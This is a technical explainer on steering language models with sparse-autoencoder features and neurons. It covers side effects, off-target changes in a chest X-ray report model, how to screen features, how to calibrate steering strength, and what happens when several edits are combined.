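Pushing an activation along one feature also moves it along others, and the effect is larger when the dictionary is more crowded. Duan measures crowding as the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbors in the dictionary. Across 300 sampled features per model, the mean was 0.39 in GPT-2 small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 2B. A push of 5 units along a typical feature therefore also moves the activation along each near neighbor by about 2 units in GPT-2 small and about 0.9 in Gemma 2 2B. Later components that respond to those neighbors will also respond to the push.

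Some of this overlap is harmless. If a dictionary has split the concept of cats into several features, the nearest neighbor of one cat feature may be another, and moving along both does what the user wanted. The crowding measure doesn't depend on meaning, so it counts that overlap the same as an overlap between comfort and vagueness.

Changing one feature can also disturb others that often fire with it. Text about drug doses usually includes patient ages, body weights and warnings, and the model's later layers have learned from such text. Turning up the dose feature alone can lead those layers to respond as if the rest were present. The effect can also spread through the text the model writes. Once the steered model has written a dose, it tends to continue with whatever usually follows one, even if the steering stops there.

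### Measuring what a feature does to the text

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a way to list these effects that includes the ones passing through the text. For each of the 16,384 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they generated 896 short texts while steering with the feature. They then fed the finished texts back through the model, recorded the average value of every SAE feature, and subtracted the averages for texts written without steering:

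$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[z]$$

The result $y$ has one entry per feature, so it lists everything the SAE can detect that is more common in the steered text than before.

Their example is a feature that activates on months. These were its six largest effects:

| Change in average activation | What the affected feature responds to |
|---|---|
| +4.58 | No clear pattern (active on 45 percent of tokens) |
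| +1.38 | The number two |
| +1.31 | The space before a number |
| +0.98 | The last digit of a year |
| +0.98 | The third digit of a year in the 2000s |
| +0.78 | The digit zero |

Steering with the month feature makes the model write years. The feature activates only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and a year usually comes next in such a date. The month feature is not among the ten largest effects of the steering. Chalnev and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, but they found similar ones. For instance, steering with a feature that activates on "say" raises a feature that activates on "hello".

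The top row is harder to interpret because its feature has no discernible meaning. The change there is the largest, more than three times the next, but a reviewer checking for side effects can't tell from it whether anything has gone wrong.

#### Working backward from the effects

With enough of these measurements, it is possible to choose the effect first and then look for a vector that produces it. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors taken from a larger dictionary for the same layer, each at a strength that raised the model's prediction error by a fixed amount. They then fitted a linear model that predicts the effects $\hat{y}$ of any vector $x$:

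$$\hat{y} = xM + b$$

Column $M_j$ of the matrix is the direction that most efficiently raises feature $j$. The offset $b$ is the change that the linear model predicts whatever the vector, which probably includes some of the common features without a clear pattern. To target feature $j$, they combine the two:

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb \rVert}$$

The first term steers toward the target feature, and the second steers away from the changes that steering tends to cause in general. The formula does not cancel side effects specific to the target, so if $M_j$ and $M_k$ point in similar directions, steering toward feature $j$ still raises feature $k$.

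SAE-Targeted Steering was tested on nine topics and attitudes, such as weddings, anger and London. GPT-4o-mini scored the texts for behavior and coherence, and the two scores were each rescaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied together. At each method's best strength, targeted vectors averaged 0.360, compared with 0.217 for vectors made from a contrast set and 0.129 for the SAE feature's own direction. The targeted vector scored highest on seven of the nine. For London it scored 0.538, while the feature's own direction scored 0.006 and never produced a mention of the city, even at high strengths.

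The London vector, when applied far above its best strength, made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. A judge who was asked only whether the text is about London would not penalize this. The scores also don't measure how many other features changed, so they are more direct evidence of better steering than of fewer side effects. On Gemma 2 9B, the targeted vectors again did best on average, though the contrast vectors sometimes beat them. Both models were base models, which continue text and aren't trained to follow instructions. The method can only target features the SAE already has.

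### Steering a model that writes X-ray reports

Side effects are easier to judge when the meaning of every output sentence can be checked. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) steered MAIRA-2, a model that takes a chest X-ray and writes the findings section of a radiology report. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the model's middle layer and had GPT-4o label nearly all of them. They tested how well a language model could use each label to predict when the feature would be active. Only 288 features (1.8 percent) scored above 0.75, and 46 percent scored below 0.5, the level of guessing.

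For steering, the researchers picked features with highly predictive labels. For each feature, they added its direction, multiplied by ten, at every token and generated reports for all 7,906 X-ray studies in their validation set. A language model then compared each report with the unsteered one. It gave one score from 0 to 1 for changes related to the feature's label and another for all other significant changes. The researchers sorted the reports into four classes using a cutoff of 0.1 on each score.

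| Outcome | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only on-target change | At most 11.3 percent of reports for any feature | A feature for describing findings without earlier images removed the comparisons with them |
| Both kinds of change | 27.4 percent for a feature labeled as detecting fluid around the lungs | The report gained a small area of fluid, and its account of a possible infection changed |
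| Only off-target change | The most common result; for several features, over half of reports had off-target change and almost none had on-target change | A feature for notifying doctors by telephone added a collapsed lung |
| No change | About 35 percent across all features | |

Overall, steering produced more off-target than on-target change. The telephone example is the worst that Bouzid and colleagues print. The steered report never mentions a phone call, but it adds findings of air around the right lung and fluid around the left, as well as the sentence "Tips in the esophagus are noted."

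In the second row, the judge gave the steered report full marks on-target and only 0.2 off-target. The original report said there was no fluid and described a patch in the left lung that might be a developing infection. In the steered report, the patch became "minimal streaky opacity" that might be a partly collapsed area of lung, with infection not completely excluded. Fluid and partial collapse often occur together, so this looks like the learned association described above. A doctor might care more about the softened warning of infection than about anything the feature's label mentions, but a score for the amount of change doesn't measure how much a change matters. The on-target change was also a false finding, since the X-ray was the same.

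The proportions are rough for other reasons too. When the original report contained only "No significant interval change", a more detailed steered report counted as a large off-target change even if every detail was right. Steering with a feature for fluid can't add fluid to a report that already describes it on both sides, so some of the missing on-target change was impossible. Comparing steered reports with unsteered ones also doesn't separate the effect of a particular feature from the disturbance that any vector of that length would cause.

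The choice of feature mattered more than the direction of steering. Across 67 features, the on-target scores for positive and negative steering had a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation for off-target scores was 0.71, so a feature that disturbed reports when turned up also tended to disturb them when turned down. If side effects depend mainly on the feature, it might be possible to identify disruptive features in advance.

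### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan tested that idea in June 2026 on 300 features from each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction, with a coefficient of 1, at the last token of 48-token Wikipedia passages. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some activated it barely or not at all, and the rest were chosen at random.

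Two measurements describe what happened. The first is stability, which asks whether the feature pushes the output the same way in every passage. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the token scores in passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell})\right|$$

A feature with the same effect everywhere scores 1. The score uses the absolute value of the cosine, so an exactly opposite effect also counts as consistent. A feature that added warnings in most passages and removed them in a few could therefore still look stable. The main screening test used this score, although Duan also calculated one without the absolute value.

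The second measurement, collateral, is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the token scores. Without the division, a feature with almost no effect would score well because it disturbs few others. The count includes later features that should change, so it measures how widely an effect spreads rather than how much harm it does.

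#### What the predictors pick up

Everything used for the prediction is available before anyone steers:

- **Geometry:** crowding, the lengths of the feature's two vectors (the one that detects and the one that steers), and how closely those two vectors align.
- **Activation:** how often and how strongly the feature fires.
- **Co-activation:** how many other features fire with it, and how evenly.
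- **Direct effect on tokens:** how large and how widely spread the token scores are when the unembedding matrix is applied straight to the direction.

A regression combined these to predict each measurement for features it had not seen. The main version left out activation strength, to show that the predictions did not rely only on identifying strong features. For the collateral count in Llama, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.631 with the measured values, compared with 0.247 for activation strength alone and 0.018 for firing frequency alone. In Gemma, it failed to predict stability (0.028).

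No single statistic worked in every model. The best predictor of collateral was crowding in GPT-2 and the size of the direct effect on tokens in Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, the strongest single relationship was between the length of the detecting vector and the version of stability without the bars, which the regression could predict to some extent (0.396). Co-activation predicted collateral poorly in the three smaller models, with correlations of 0.20 or less. This is mild evidence against co-activation as a major cause, at least within a single pass through the model. The test could not detect effects that build up as the model writes.

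#### Choosing features with the screen

As a more practical test of whether the regression could pick good features, Duan ranked unseen features by predicted cleanliness, took 25 to 32 from each end, and steered with them on new passages. The two groups had similar predicted effect sizes.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
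|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Collateral is only comparable within a row, because the dictionaries differ. In GPT-2, the predicted-clean features were better on both measures, though the difference in collateral is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia, only the difference in stability is reliable, and part of it may be due to the clean features having larger effects than the messy ones. In Gemma, the clean features had slightly less collateral, but effect sizes were again slightly unequal. The clearest result on collateral is in Llama, where the clean features had about a quarter less with matched effect sizes, but there was no reliable difference in stability.

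For a translator working with Llama 3.1 8B, the screen would be useful for ordering candidate features, so that testing starts with those likely to disturb the least. But the features rated clean still had a stability of only 0.22, and "clean" here means cleaner than the worst. The screen also doesn't account for what a feature means. It could rank a feature for playing down symptoms as very clean, and changing that feature might indeed disturb little else.

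The screen also requires someone to steer with a few hundred features first, so that the regression has data to learn from, and a new dictionary probably means starting again. When Duan replaced the Llama dictionary with one four times as large, side effects remained predictable, but the screen, now using a different set of predictors, gave an advantage in stability instead of collateral. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral also depended on steering strength, holding at coefficients of 0.5 and 1 but not at 2. The study covers single features, and an edit set that steers several at once can add interactions that no ranking of individual features would reveal.

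### The dispute over how tangled models are

People usually work with SAE features because they think a model's own neurons are too polysemantic to use. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, the company behind Auto Steer, argued that this view is largely mistaken. If they are right, some of the interference between features during steering comes from the SAE dictionaries rather than the models.

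In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two can have different jobs. Another 7 percent or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. By contrast, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's explanations in 2023 captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, or 1.7 percent.

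Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts detecting new things related to what it already detects. One neuron started with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think its inputs were unrelated. Cammarata also reports that the last layer of an old image model, which had seemed hopelessly mixed, became 99 to 100 percent readable after ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with no change in its size or training data.

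The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in those subnetworks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. The paper also traces how other neurons drive each neuron and use its output, and groups these patterns into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

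AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. With a description, a judge could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random one 95 percent of the time, and the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The second result is more impressive because random passages are easy controls, as the tests with hard negatives showed.

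Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. One of their examples is a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. The link may be spelling, since both words end in the same letters, but that is a guess. A mode like this is easy to miss with ordinary test texts, and someone who turned the neuron up to get more about Colorado would have no warning of it.

#### Support and objections

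Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate the part of a layer that contains the neurons. Many of the learned features turned out to be single neurons. The others varied more between training runs, which makes it risky to treat a dictionary entry as a fact about the model.

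The replies mostly concern the scope of the evidence. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent allowance to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent while the count per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model Goodfire tested, counting an always-on subnetwork raises the share kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8 to about 18 percent. Neither figure measures whether the neurons are readable. A separate study of the 90 percent claim was still to come.

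testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the conclusions rest on, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. The question matters especially for steering, which puts the model into states that ordinary text may never produce. A description that is accurate on ten billion tokens of normal text may not hold there.

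Cammarata concedes that the 90 percent figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These topics are related, so it is fair to call them one job when the aim is to understand the network. But someone steering the model may need to separate related behaviors. A neuron that covered both comforting words and claims that a symptom is harmless could count as having one job with a related offshoot, but it would still be the wrong neuron for the helpline.

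#### What readable neurons would change for steering

A neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A translator could therefore list neurons instead of SAE features in an edit set and steer with their vectors. This requires no dictionary training, and neurons are certain to exist in the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by what activates them and what they add to the output steer open models about as well as trained methods do.

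Neurons could steer equally well without causing fewer side effects, and the first-order account gives no reason to expect those effects to vanish. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons writing into 4,096 dimensions, so their vectors must overlap too. Later layers also respond to a neuron's vector through the same gradients as to any other vector. A readable neuron would make the intended part of the change easier to identify, but the model could still connect reassurance with staying at home.

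A gap also remains between what activates a unit and what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a Llama neuron that adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings: text about a password cracker called John the Ripper, and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, which is encouraging. But in normal use the neuron adds "John" only when the context calls for it, whereas steering adds the neuron's vector regardless of context, so the context no longer keeps the effect appropriate.

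Removing a behavior could be harder than adding one. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Someone who wanted the helpline model to stop giving false comfort might therefore have to check a long list of neurons, each with a sensible description, to find out which ones also help it give comfort that is true.

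## Setting the strength of the intervention

After finding a suitable feature, a translator still has to choose a value for it, and requests rarely contain a number. The helpline's manager might ask for replies that are "slightly more reassuring". The translator has to turn "slightly" into a coefficient, which sets how far the activation moves, and no fixed rule relates that distance to the change in the replies. The same coefficient can have no visible effect in one model and ruin the text in another.

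### Why the same number means different things

The effect of a push depends partly on its length compared with the length, or norm, of the activation it changes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports average norms at one layer of three small models, along with the strongest pushes in its main tests:

| Model | Average norm | Strongest push | Push as a share of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
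| Qwen3 1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | 400 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | 10 | 29% |

A push of 10 is substantial in Llama, but in Qwen it is less than 1 percent of the activation's length. A push of 1,000 in Llama would be nearly 29 times as long as the activation.

If the push is at right angles to the activation, Pythagoras' theorem gives the new length:

$$\frac{\lVert h'\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert} = \sqrt{1+\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lVert h\rVert}\right)^2}$$

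Adding a vector of norm 1,000 to an activation of norm 1,577 lengthens the activation by about 18 percent and turns it by 32 degrees. But activations on the tokens that Qwen writes have an average norm of only about 840, and adding the same vector to an activation of that size lengthens it by about 55 percent and turns it by 50 degrees. The change in direction probably matters more than the change in length, because later layers rescale activations before using them.

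When the researchers steered Qwen with a single feature at −1,000, the activations lengthened by an average of 57 percent. They attribute this to the shorter activations of the tokens the model writes, but they also say they measured it on the prompt. A few unusually long activations could also explain it. For example, if nine tokens have a norm of 840 and a tenth has a norm of 8,210, the average norm is 1,577. Steering still lengthens nine of the ten activations by 55 percent, and the average lengthening is 50 percent. The median norm is therefore a safer basis than the mean for setting the strength.

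Activation norms also change with depth. On ordinary prose, the norm in Llama 3.1 8B roughly equals the layer number, so a push of 8 is about half the norm at layer 15 and less than a third at layer 27.

The number of steered tokens matters even more. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, looked for the lowest strength at which most outputs became corrupted:

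| Tokens steered | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

A strength of 10 is well within the limit for steering the last prompt token but more than three times the limit for steering every token. The outputs were at most 32 tokens long, so the limits may be lower for longer text.

Even in a fixed setup, the right strength varies from prompt to prompt. Gao and colleagues explain this by comparing a shared steering vector with the ideal push for one input, which would move its activation to that of a fluent answer expressing the concept. The shared vector always differs slightly from this ideal. An error in one direction helps the concept appear, while an equally large error in another direction brings in competing concepts that delay or suppress it. They prove that the difference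 between the two activations isn't enough to identify the kind of error, because a model has more concepts than dimensions and many different mixtures of concepts add up to the same difference. The proof assumes that concepts combine by addition, but it suggests that some variation between prompts will remain however carefully someone chooses the vector.

### How the output changes as strength rises

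Halving a coefficient doesn't halve the behavior. If a strength of 4 makes 80 percent of answers cheerful, a strength of 2 may make almost none cheerful. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derived predictions from a simplified language model where every token belongs to exactly one concept, and tested them on eleven real models. As strength increased, the requested concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with little change at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau.

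The damage follows a different curve. For small strengths, the increase in the model's average prediction error is

$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,V\alpha^2$$

where $V$ measures how unevenly the steering vector favors some tokens over others. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. The formula has no term that could make the error fall, so in this model any steering has a cost.

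As the intervention gets stronger, the probability of most individual tokens rises, peaks and then falls as a few others become dominant. The strength at which a token peaks varies with context. In the simplified model, tokens unrelated to the concept peak before related ones do, which leaves a range of strengths where the concept is prominent but the output has not yet narrowed to a few tokens. Anthropic's 2024 study of steering also found a usable range.

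At extreme strengths, the push swamps everything else in the activation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the scores for the next token then approach

$$W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

which contains the steering vector $v$ but nothing from the prompt. When they steered toward joy at a strength of 200, the likeliest next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". If a steered model gives similar answers to unrelated questions, the strength is far too high.

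### A second behavior from the same feature

A higher coefficient can also change which behavior appears. The steering-grid study tested this with the Qwen feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" by asking the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collecting 96 answers at each strength.

| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers that failed the usual checks | Vocabulary diversity (unsteered = 1) |
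|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 |

Turning the feature up made disclaimers rarer, which suggests that the label did not fully describe the feature. At +500, the model instead wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought and the implications of self-examination." Most of these answers soon repeated their own phrases. Only 12 of the 96 had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

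In a cleaner example, turning a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B down to −200 cut the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 percent, and all 36 answers used a collective "we". Their vocabulary was nearly as varied as usual, and 32 of the 36 passed the stricter test for repeated phrases. Someone who turned this feature down to get fewer disclaimers would also get a persona that speaks as a group, which they would have no reason to expect from the label.

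Not every feature causes such a switch. In Qwen, turning up a feature for humans creating art steadily increased philosophical vocabulary up to a strength of +500. Another feature seemed to switch behavior at +1,000, but 88.9 percent of the answers at that strength were broken. The researchers then screened the 50 features most associated with Qwen's introspective style and found no further convincing case. They don't estimate how common these switches are, because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths that changed its style.

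### Strengths that are safe only one at a time

An edit set usually changes several features, and strengths that work for each feature alone may fail in combination. The researchers chose three Qwen features, with labels for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder about the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes, explanations of car engines, and instructions for changing a tire intact. When they suppressed all three at that strength, a tomato soup recipe kept its layout but was full of misspellings and invented codes, and an explanation of an engine kept repeating "high-pressure".

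Part of the reason is the length of the combined push. Each direction has length 1, and their pairwise cosine similarities are −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so their sum has length

$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

Three edits of 500 therefore make a single push of about 956, nearly twice as long as any of them alone. For an edit set with different strengths, the general formula is

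$$\Big\lVert \sum_i \alpha_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \alpha_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} \alpha_i \alpha_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Ten perpendicular features, each added at strength 500, have a combined length of 1,581, about the length of Qwen's average activation. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.25, the combined length is about 2,850. A translator that picks each strength in a separate test doesn't measure this total. It could scale the whole set down, for example to about 262 for each of the three Qwen features, which brings their combined length back to 500, but each edit might then be too weak to have its intended effect.

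#### Matching the size of the push

To test whether length alone explained the result, the researchers compared the combined edit with other edits that distorted Qwen's activations by a similar amount. They counted the answers that contained invented codes like those in the recipe.

| Push | Average lengthening | Answers with invented codes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 57% | 1 of 90 |
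| All three features, −500 each | 50% | 7 of 72 |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 58% | 6 of 2,400 |

The random directions rarely caused this kind of damage, and three of their six cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". But they still reduced vocabulary diversity to 0.65 of normal, compared with 0.56 for the three features, and more of their answers failed the usual checks (8.5 percent against 4.2 percent).

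The researchers also tried suppressing five unrelated sets of three features with the same combined length. None of the 360 answers contained invented codes, but 8 to 54 percent of answers failed the usual checks, depending on the set. Suppressing three meaningful features this strongly is therefore risky in general, but the invented codes are specific to the original three.

The contrast with random directions is sharper in the other models. In Gemma, turning up three features together broke 58.3 percent of answers to unrelated requests, while random pushes of the same length broke 1.7 percent. In Llama, suppressing three features broke 20.8 percent, while random pushes broke none of the 120 answers.

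In Llama, it is also easy to mistake the effect of a larger edit for an interaction between features. Suppressing one feature alone at −10, the strength used for each of the three, caused no failures. At −17.9, which matches the combined length of the three edits, suppressing that feature alone broke 12.5 percent of answers. The three together broke 20.8 percent, but with only 24 answers in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Anyone who blames a combination of edits for bad output should first test one of them at the combined strength.

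### Why the usual checks found nothing wrong

The usual checks flag an answer only if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats the same word six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. An answer can degenerate without meeting any of these conditions. When the researchers turned all three Qwen features up to +500, no answers failed the checks, even though vocabulary diversity on the unrelated requests had fallen to 35% of normal.

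The measure of diversity was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. A 200-word answer with 120 different words scores 0.6. If the steered answer also has 200 words but 42 different ones, it scores 0.21, which is 35% of the original score. Longer texts naturally score lower, so the comparison is only fair between answers of similar length.

Diversity can't replace the usual checks, because some broken text has a varied vocabulary. With the three features at −1,000, 30.6 percent of answers failed those checks, but diversity was 95 percent of normal.

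Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, on the theory that broken text is improbable. This can favor broken text over coherent text, because a loop is easy to predict once it has started, while coherent text in a new voice is surprising. One feature made Qwen write strings of words separated by commas, which were only 1.3 times as surprising as normal text. The contemplative answers were 6.8 times as surprising as normal text.

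The study has several limitations. The researchers chose the cutoff for vocabulary variety by inspection, and no human raters judged coherence. The Qwen and Gemma SAEs came from versions of those models without instruction training. The features all relate to how models answer introspective questions. The main comparisons use only six prompts, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters.

### A sweep scored on behavior and fluency

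The most direct way to choose a coefficient is to try many and grade the results. One attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude did this with the open model Llama 3.1 8B and a feature for the Eiffel Tower. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. But when asked for business ideas, it mentioned the tower at 11 and not at 8.

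Templeton and colleagues found strengths of five to ten times a feature's maximum activation useful in Claude. This feature's strongest recorded activation was 4.77, so the same range would have meant strengths of about 24 to 48, but almost all of Llama's output was gibberish at strengths above 20.

The sweep used 50 prompts and the *AxBench* grades for concept, instruction and fluency. The best strength was about half the activation's norm, and the range of good strengths around it was narrow. At the best strength, the grades were about 0.75, 1.5 and 1.0, which average 1.08. A perfect answer without steering gets 0, 2 and 2, which average 1.33, so choosing the strength by a plain average would have meant not steering at all. *AxBench* uses the harmonic mean, which is zero for the unsteered answer.

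On 400 prompts set aside for evaluation, the average grades were 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78. The harmonic mean of these averages is 1.00, but the harmonic means of individual answers averaged 0.44, because the answers that mentioned the tower were often not the fluent ones. A simple instruction in the prompt scored 1.67.

Clamping the feature led to more mentions of the tower than adding it did, without making the text worse. Steering eight features instead of one barely helped. Penalizing repeated words improved fluency, but it also removes repetition, which is one of the easiest signs that the strength is too high.

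#### Calibrating to a limit on damage

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a more orderly search. The first step would be to find the strength at which the text clearly degenerates, and the second to look below it for the strength that produces most of the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. For a request containing "slightly", the second step should find the lowest strength that produces the agreed amount of change.

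In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) used a similar idea to compare steering methods fairly. For each method, they searched for the strengths that gave coherence scores just above and below a target, such as 80 out of 100, and estimated how strongly the trait appeared at the target score. Without this step, a method can look better only because it ran at a gentler setting.

Whatever the search, the final score has to come from prompts it didn't use.

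### Letting the strength vary by token

Ordinary instructions don't affect every token equally. Heyman and Vandeputte showed this by feeding a model the same reply twice, once after a prompt that asked for flattery and once after the same prompt without that request. The difference between the two activations at each token measures the instruction's effect, which was strong on some tokens and almost absent on others.

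Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns to imitate that pattern:

$$h' = h + \alpha \max(0,\ w \cdot h + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $w$ and $b$ set the strength of the push based on the activation $h$. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 on one token and −0.4 on the next, the first gets a push of $1.5\alpha$ and the second gets none. The training examples include only coherent replies in which the prompt produced the behavior.

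The test on Llama 3.1 8B used three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. At a coherence of 80, PSR at one layer scored 98.8 out of 100 for the traits. A constant push trained in the same way scored 89.0, and the usual difference of averages scored 49.8. When the methods had to be as coherent as ordinary prompting, those scores fell to 74.7, 50.1 and 30.2, while prompting scored 95.7.

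The advantage of varying the strength nearly disappeared when the push could act at every layer. With the push at every layer and coherence matched to that of prompting, PSR scored 96.4 and the constant push 91.3, and on a smaller Llama model the constant push did better. With Gemma 2 9B, the all-layer version scored slightly higher than prompting on *AxBench* (1.120 against 1.075) but lower on formatting instructions (71.9 percent against 85.7 percent). Some of those instructions include a number, such as three sections, which a single direction for "sections" can't express.

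PSR determines where to intervene, but someone still has to choose $\alpha$. It also needs a prompt that already produces the behavior, and it will reproduce any misreading of the request in that prompt.

### Fixing the largest effect on any token

The company Guide Labs avoids some of the problems with features by building named concepts into its models during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 33,732 such concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of always writing the next token. An automated system labeled over a trillion tokens of training text with the concepts, and the model learned a direction for each concept. Just before the output, the model expresses its activation as a sum of these directions, a larger set of unnamed directions,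 and a remainder.

The names therefore come before the directions, the reverse of the order in an SAE. A name can still be wrong, because the labels mark passages rather than individual words, and the training doesn't require a concept's direction to promote the words that express it.

To set the strength $\gamma$, Madsen and colleagues look at how much the direction $e_c$, which has length 1, raises the score of each token $y$ in the vocabulary. They then scale it so that the largest increase equals a fixed target $\tau$:

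$$\gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\, (e_c \cdot W_y)}$$

Here $W_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $y$. Suppose the target is 4. A concept that raises the logit of its most affected token by 0.5 per unit of strength gets a strength of 8, and one that raises it by 2 gets a strength of 2. The same target then works for every concept without a separate sweep. The same calculation would be possible for SAE features.

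The rule equalizes the peak effect on a single token, but that doesn't necessarily equalize behavior. A concept tied to one rare word and a style that slightly favors a thousand words would get the same peak effect. The calculation also ignores the layers between the intervention and the output, even though the system adds the direction at several consecutive layers and its effect accumulates.

Negative strengths need separate treatment. Subtracting a direction lowers the scores of tokens that point the same way but raises those of tokens that point the opposite way. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic publishing from the token scores, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their solution is to lower the scores of the related tokens and leave the others alone:

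$$\ell_y \rightarrow \ell_y - s\,\max(0,\ e_c \cdot W_y)$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the token's score and $s$ is the strength of the suppression.

In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested steering in Steerling-8B on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the average quality score fell 16 percent, from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen reports a harmonic mean of 0.997 as evidence that both stay high together. But this is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it would be the same if half the answers expressed the concept but were badly written and the other half were fluent but ignored it. The Eiffel Tower experiment shows how much this figure can differ from the average of each answer's harmonic mean. The test also compares steering only against no steering, so it doesn't show how much the calibration rule contributes.

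### A procedure for the sweep

For the helpline, the sweep starts with the manager, who has to say what "slightly" means in the replies.

1. Agree on a target for the behavior score. Suppose the manager wants the average reassurance score to rise from 2.6 to 3.0 out of 5.
2. Measure the median norm of the activations at the layer and tokens the edit will change, and express strength as a share of it.
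3. Steer with the whole edit set at once, keeping the ratios between features fixed. Double the strength from 0.05 until the text breaks down.
4. Test at least five strengths below that point on 50 or more prompts, with several replies to each, including prompts outside the scope of the request. Grade behavior, fluency and everything that must stay the same for each reply.
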